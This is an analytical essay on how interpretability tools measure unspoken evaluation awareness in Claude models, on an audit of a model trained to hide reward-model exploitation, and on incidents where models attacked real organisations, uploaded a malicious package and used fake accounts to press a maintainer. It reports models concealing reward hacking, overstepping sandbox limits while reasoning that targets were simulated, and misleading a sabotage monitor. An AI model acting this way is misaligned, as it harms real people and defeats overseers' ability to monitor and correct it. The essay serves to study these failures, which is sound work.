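Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97 per cent of them.

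For comparison, they applied the same procedure to 50 internal coding conversations that were not tests. It flagged two (4 per cent), both about designing evaluations, and they took that rate as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never expressed suspicion.

The noise floor is uncertain, because two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. An evaluation at 6 or 7 per cent could therefore easily be noise. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed how suspicious the model ought to be. When the researchers pushed its activations towards or away from a representation of being tested, measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or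 stayed the same, although several of the differences were within noise.

These experiments show that the measure moves in the right direction, but not what any particular value means. A value of 20 per cent, for example, doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore call it a relative measure, suitable for comparing evaluations or conditions.

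The rule in step 4 illustrates the problem. Suppose that each explanation has the same small chance p of showing awareness, independently of the others. Then

share of conversations counted as aware = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

If p is 0.6 per cent, the share is 26 per cent. For the same model, it would be 6 per cent with 10 tokens per conversation and 70 per cent with 200. Real tokens aren't independent, but the percentage would still depend on how many the researchers sampled. Sampling can also make the figure too low. On a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, measured awareness was lower than the awareness Opus expressed in words, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage in a response of several thousand.

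Anthropic's public post reports signs of awareness on 16 per cent of runs of a test about destructive coding, on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The figure for ordinary conversations gives readers some of the context they need to interpret the other two. But the post omits the rule about 50 tokens and the 4 per cent figure for coding conversations, which would be a closer comparison for a coding benchmark.

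At least one reader, Karanjkar, took the percentage literally. *Anthropic NLAs* opens with the claim that 26 per cent of the time Claude works on a SWE-bench problem, "it knows it's being evaluated". This treats the share of flagged conversations as a measure of how often the model knew this. It also leaves out what the model may have recognised. Some explanations mention SWE-bench by name, and recognising a famous set of coding problems is different from suspecting a safety test. The figure doesn't show whether Opus behaved differently as a result, which someone deciding on a release would need to know.

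### An audit with a known answer

Researchers cannot directly check an auditing tool's claim about what a model suspects, so they also test such tools on models deliberately trained to hide a known behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit its reward model, the system that scores responses during training. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 errors that all reward models supposedly make. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and hide that it was doing so. As a result, it put chocolate into recipes and avoided recommending a visit to the doctor.

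The auditors were AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, an agent's report had to establish the root cause of the model's odd habits, not just list them. The root cause was that the model had learned that these habits exploited documented errors.

| What the agents could use | Result |
|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder, no training data | Found the root cause in 12–15% of runs |
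| Other tools, no training data | Under 3% |
| Search of all the training data | The autoencoder raised the success rate |
| Search of the first-stage documents only | Search alone did well, and the autoencoder didn't help |

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into learned features, didn't reliably help in any of these settings. They produced features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits. An overseer given an accurate list of these features could still have not known what was wrong with the model. The natural language autoencoder helped agents see what the habits had in common, though it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

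Agents that could search all the training data did worse than those that could search only the first-stage documents. The agents with full access seemed to assume the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there. Success depended mainly on where the agents searched, and the autoencoder was almost a distraction for those that already had the right documents.

Some features of the test may have made it easier than a real audit. The researchers chose the layer because earlier work had found a relevant feature there, and the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. They also changed the grading instructions, which had undervalued evidence from the model's internals, to give credit for it. This change was sensible, but it probably favours the new tool.

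Even the best agents without training data failed in at least 85 per cent of runs. At a success rate of 13 per cent, an overseer would need five independent runs for an even chance that at least one was right:

1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

The overseer would then have to pick the correct report out of five. In the test, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using instructions that defined the right answer, which a human overseer would not have. Teams of people had played an earlier version of this game, but without these autoencoders, so it is unknown whether people would recognise a correct report or be persuaded by a wrong one. The published results also cover only a model with a hidden motive, so they don't show how often the same agents would accuse a normal model of having one.

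### What Claude "believed"

The clearest documented misreading of a model's state is Anthropic's explanation, later withdrawn, of why Claude models attacked real organisations during security exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) disclosed that the models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation.

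The evidence for this was that Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. Six weeks later, Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless.

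These accounts imply different remedies. If the models were sincerely mistaken about whether the targets were real, the main task is to isolate the test environment properly. If they would have continued despite good evidence that the targets were real, the models also need to be corrected.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The September assessment combines several kinds of evidence about the model's state:

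| Evidence | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs shown to fresh copies of the model, one at a time | The copies judged 79% to come from real systems; during the incident, the model clearly said so for 1% | Doesn't show what the model represented during the incident |
| Template lens, which compares activations with those that usually precede a given word | Words such as "probably" registered at 11.6% of positions where the model called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in a control | Gives only single words |
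| Autoencoder, original reasoning | A "this is real" signal in 44 of 234 actions (19%) where the model referred to a simulation | Can invent claims |
| Autoencoder, answers to later questions | Signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | May only describe the text |

Anthropic calls the evidence from internals inconclusive on its own and only "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. It also gives an innocent reading of the last row. In those answers Mythos 5 was arguing that the environment was simulated, so an explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text it was writing.

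The 19 per cent figure has a similar problem. One of the published examples describes "a real Stripe Checkout page", where "real" could mean working rather than broken. Or the activation may have encoded only that a payment page had loaded, and the verbaliser may have added "real". Anthropic excluded cases where the surrounding text used the word "real" or questioned the simulation, which removes the most obvious source of error. But it gives a comparison rate only for the template lens, not for the autoencoder, so it's hard to tell how unusual 19 per cent is.

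The assessment's own summary keeps most of the caveats. A table near the top summarises the finding in a phrase that includes the word "weakly". A less careful chart title further down states that the explanations "imply rationalization", and the innocent reading appears only in the text.

The experiments on behaviour are more useful for choosing a remedy. Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real and re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic can therefore say that clearer hints wouldn't have been enough, without settling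 what the model believed.

Similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different result. The model recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model accessed the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining access was reading data. So "the models thought they were in a simulation" would have been a poor summary of this incident, whatever their activations showed.

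Mythos 5's own account of events also misled an automated monitor designed to catch sabotage and reckless actions. When Anthropic gave it the record of the incident, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

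### Two reports on the same attack

A separate incident occurred in July during a security exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Mythos 5, which had internet access by design, submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

Anthropic and AISI both published analyses on 23 October. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) focused on how alignment failures contributed to the incident. The technical report behind AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), relied on simulated versions of the exercise, the model's reasoning and its answers to questions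 about the exercise's scope.

AISI found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. These findings concern what the model wrote and did. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) explains that AISI could not establish whether the reasoning caused the behaviour or only justified a strategy the model was already following.

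Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models do much better in these tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

Some evidence supports Anthropic's view. In its September simulations, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to take severely harmful actions even when they did. But AISI's alternative could involve suspicion that doesn't appear in the models' written reasoning. The measure of unspoken awareness is not well suited to testing this, because it has been validated only for comparisons within Opus 4.6, and comparing two models would normally mean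 comparing the output of two different autoencoders.

The disagreement also shows that an overseer learns little from "the model thought it was in a test" without also being told whether the belief made the model behave better or worse. Mythos 5 used the idea of a simulation to justify attacking, while AISI worries that the same idea makes newer models behave well.

### What the press kept

The fullest press account, by the small technology site XenoSpectrum, has an estimated reading time of 40 minutes. It included the disagreement between the two bodies and explained that AISI's count of 19 unauthorised actions didn't mean 19 separate incidents. Yet it opens by stating that Mythos 5 "mistook" the developer's project for a target, which describes a sincere error. Anthropic had withdrawn the same kind of claim in September, and AISI's findings don't establish whether the error was sincere.

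Tech Times UK published a much shorter account, under a headline about an AI that continued its attack "even when tests flagged the risk to real people". The article clarifies further down that researchers had asked the model about harm separately from the runs in which it attacked, so the results don't mean that it received a warning and then carried on every time. Someone who read only the headline would miss this correction.

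The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly reported that finding the September incidents had required a scan of about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began that scan, and the most reassuring result was that it found nothing else of similar severity.

Summaries reported rates of behaviour more accurately than claims about internals. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* correctly reported that severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80 per cent of simulated runs for Mythos 5 to about 30 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Readers could still mistake these figures for rates in ordinary use, but the automated tester was trying to provoke such actions.

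Other misreadings are possible but undocumented. An overseer might take the autoencoder's 19 per cent figure as the probability that Mythos 5 knew its targets were real, when it is the share of certain actions that carried a signal. Another might be reassured that Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Tools that gave only weak evidence of hidden doubt could also have missed hidden dishonesty, so that finding is only weak evidence that the model was honest.
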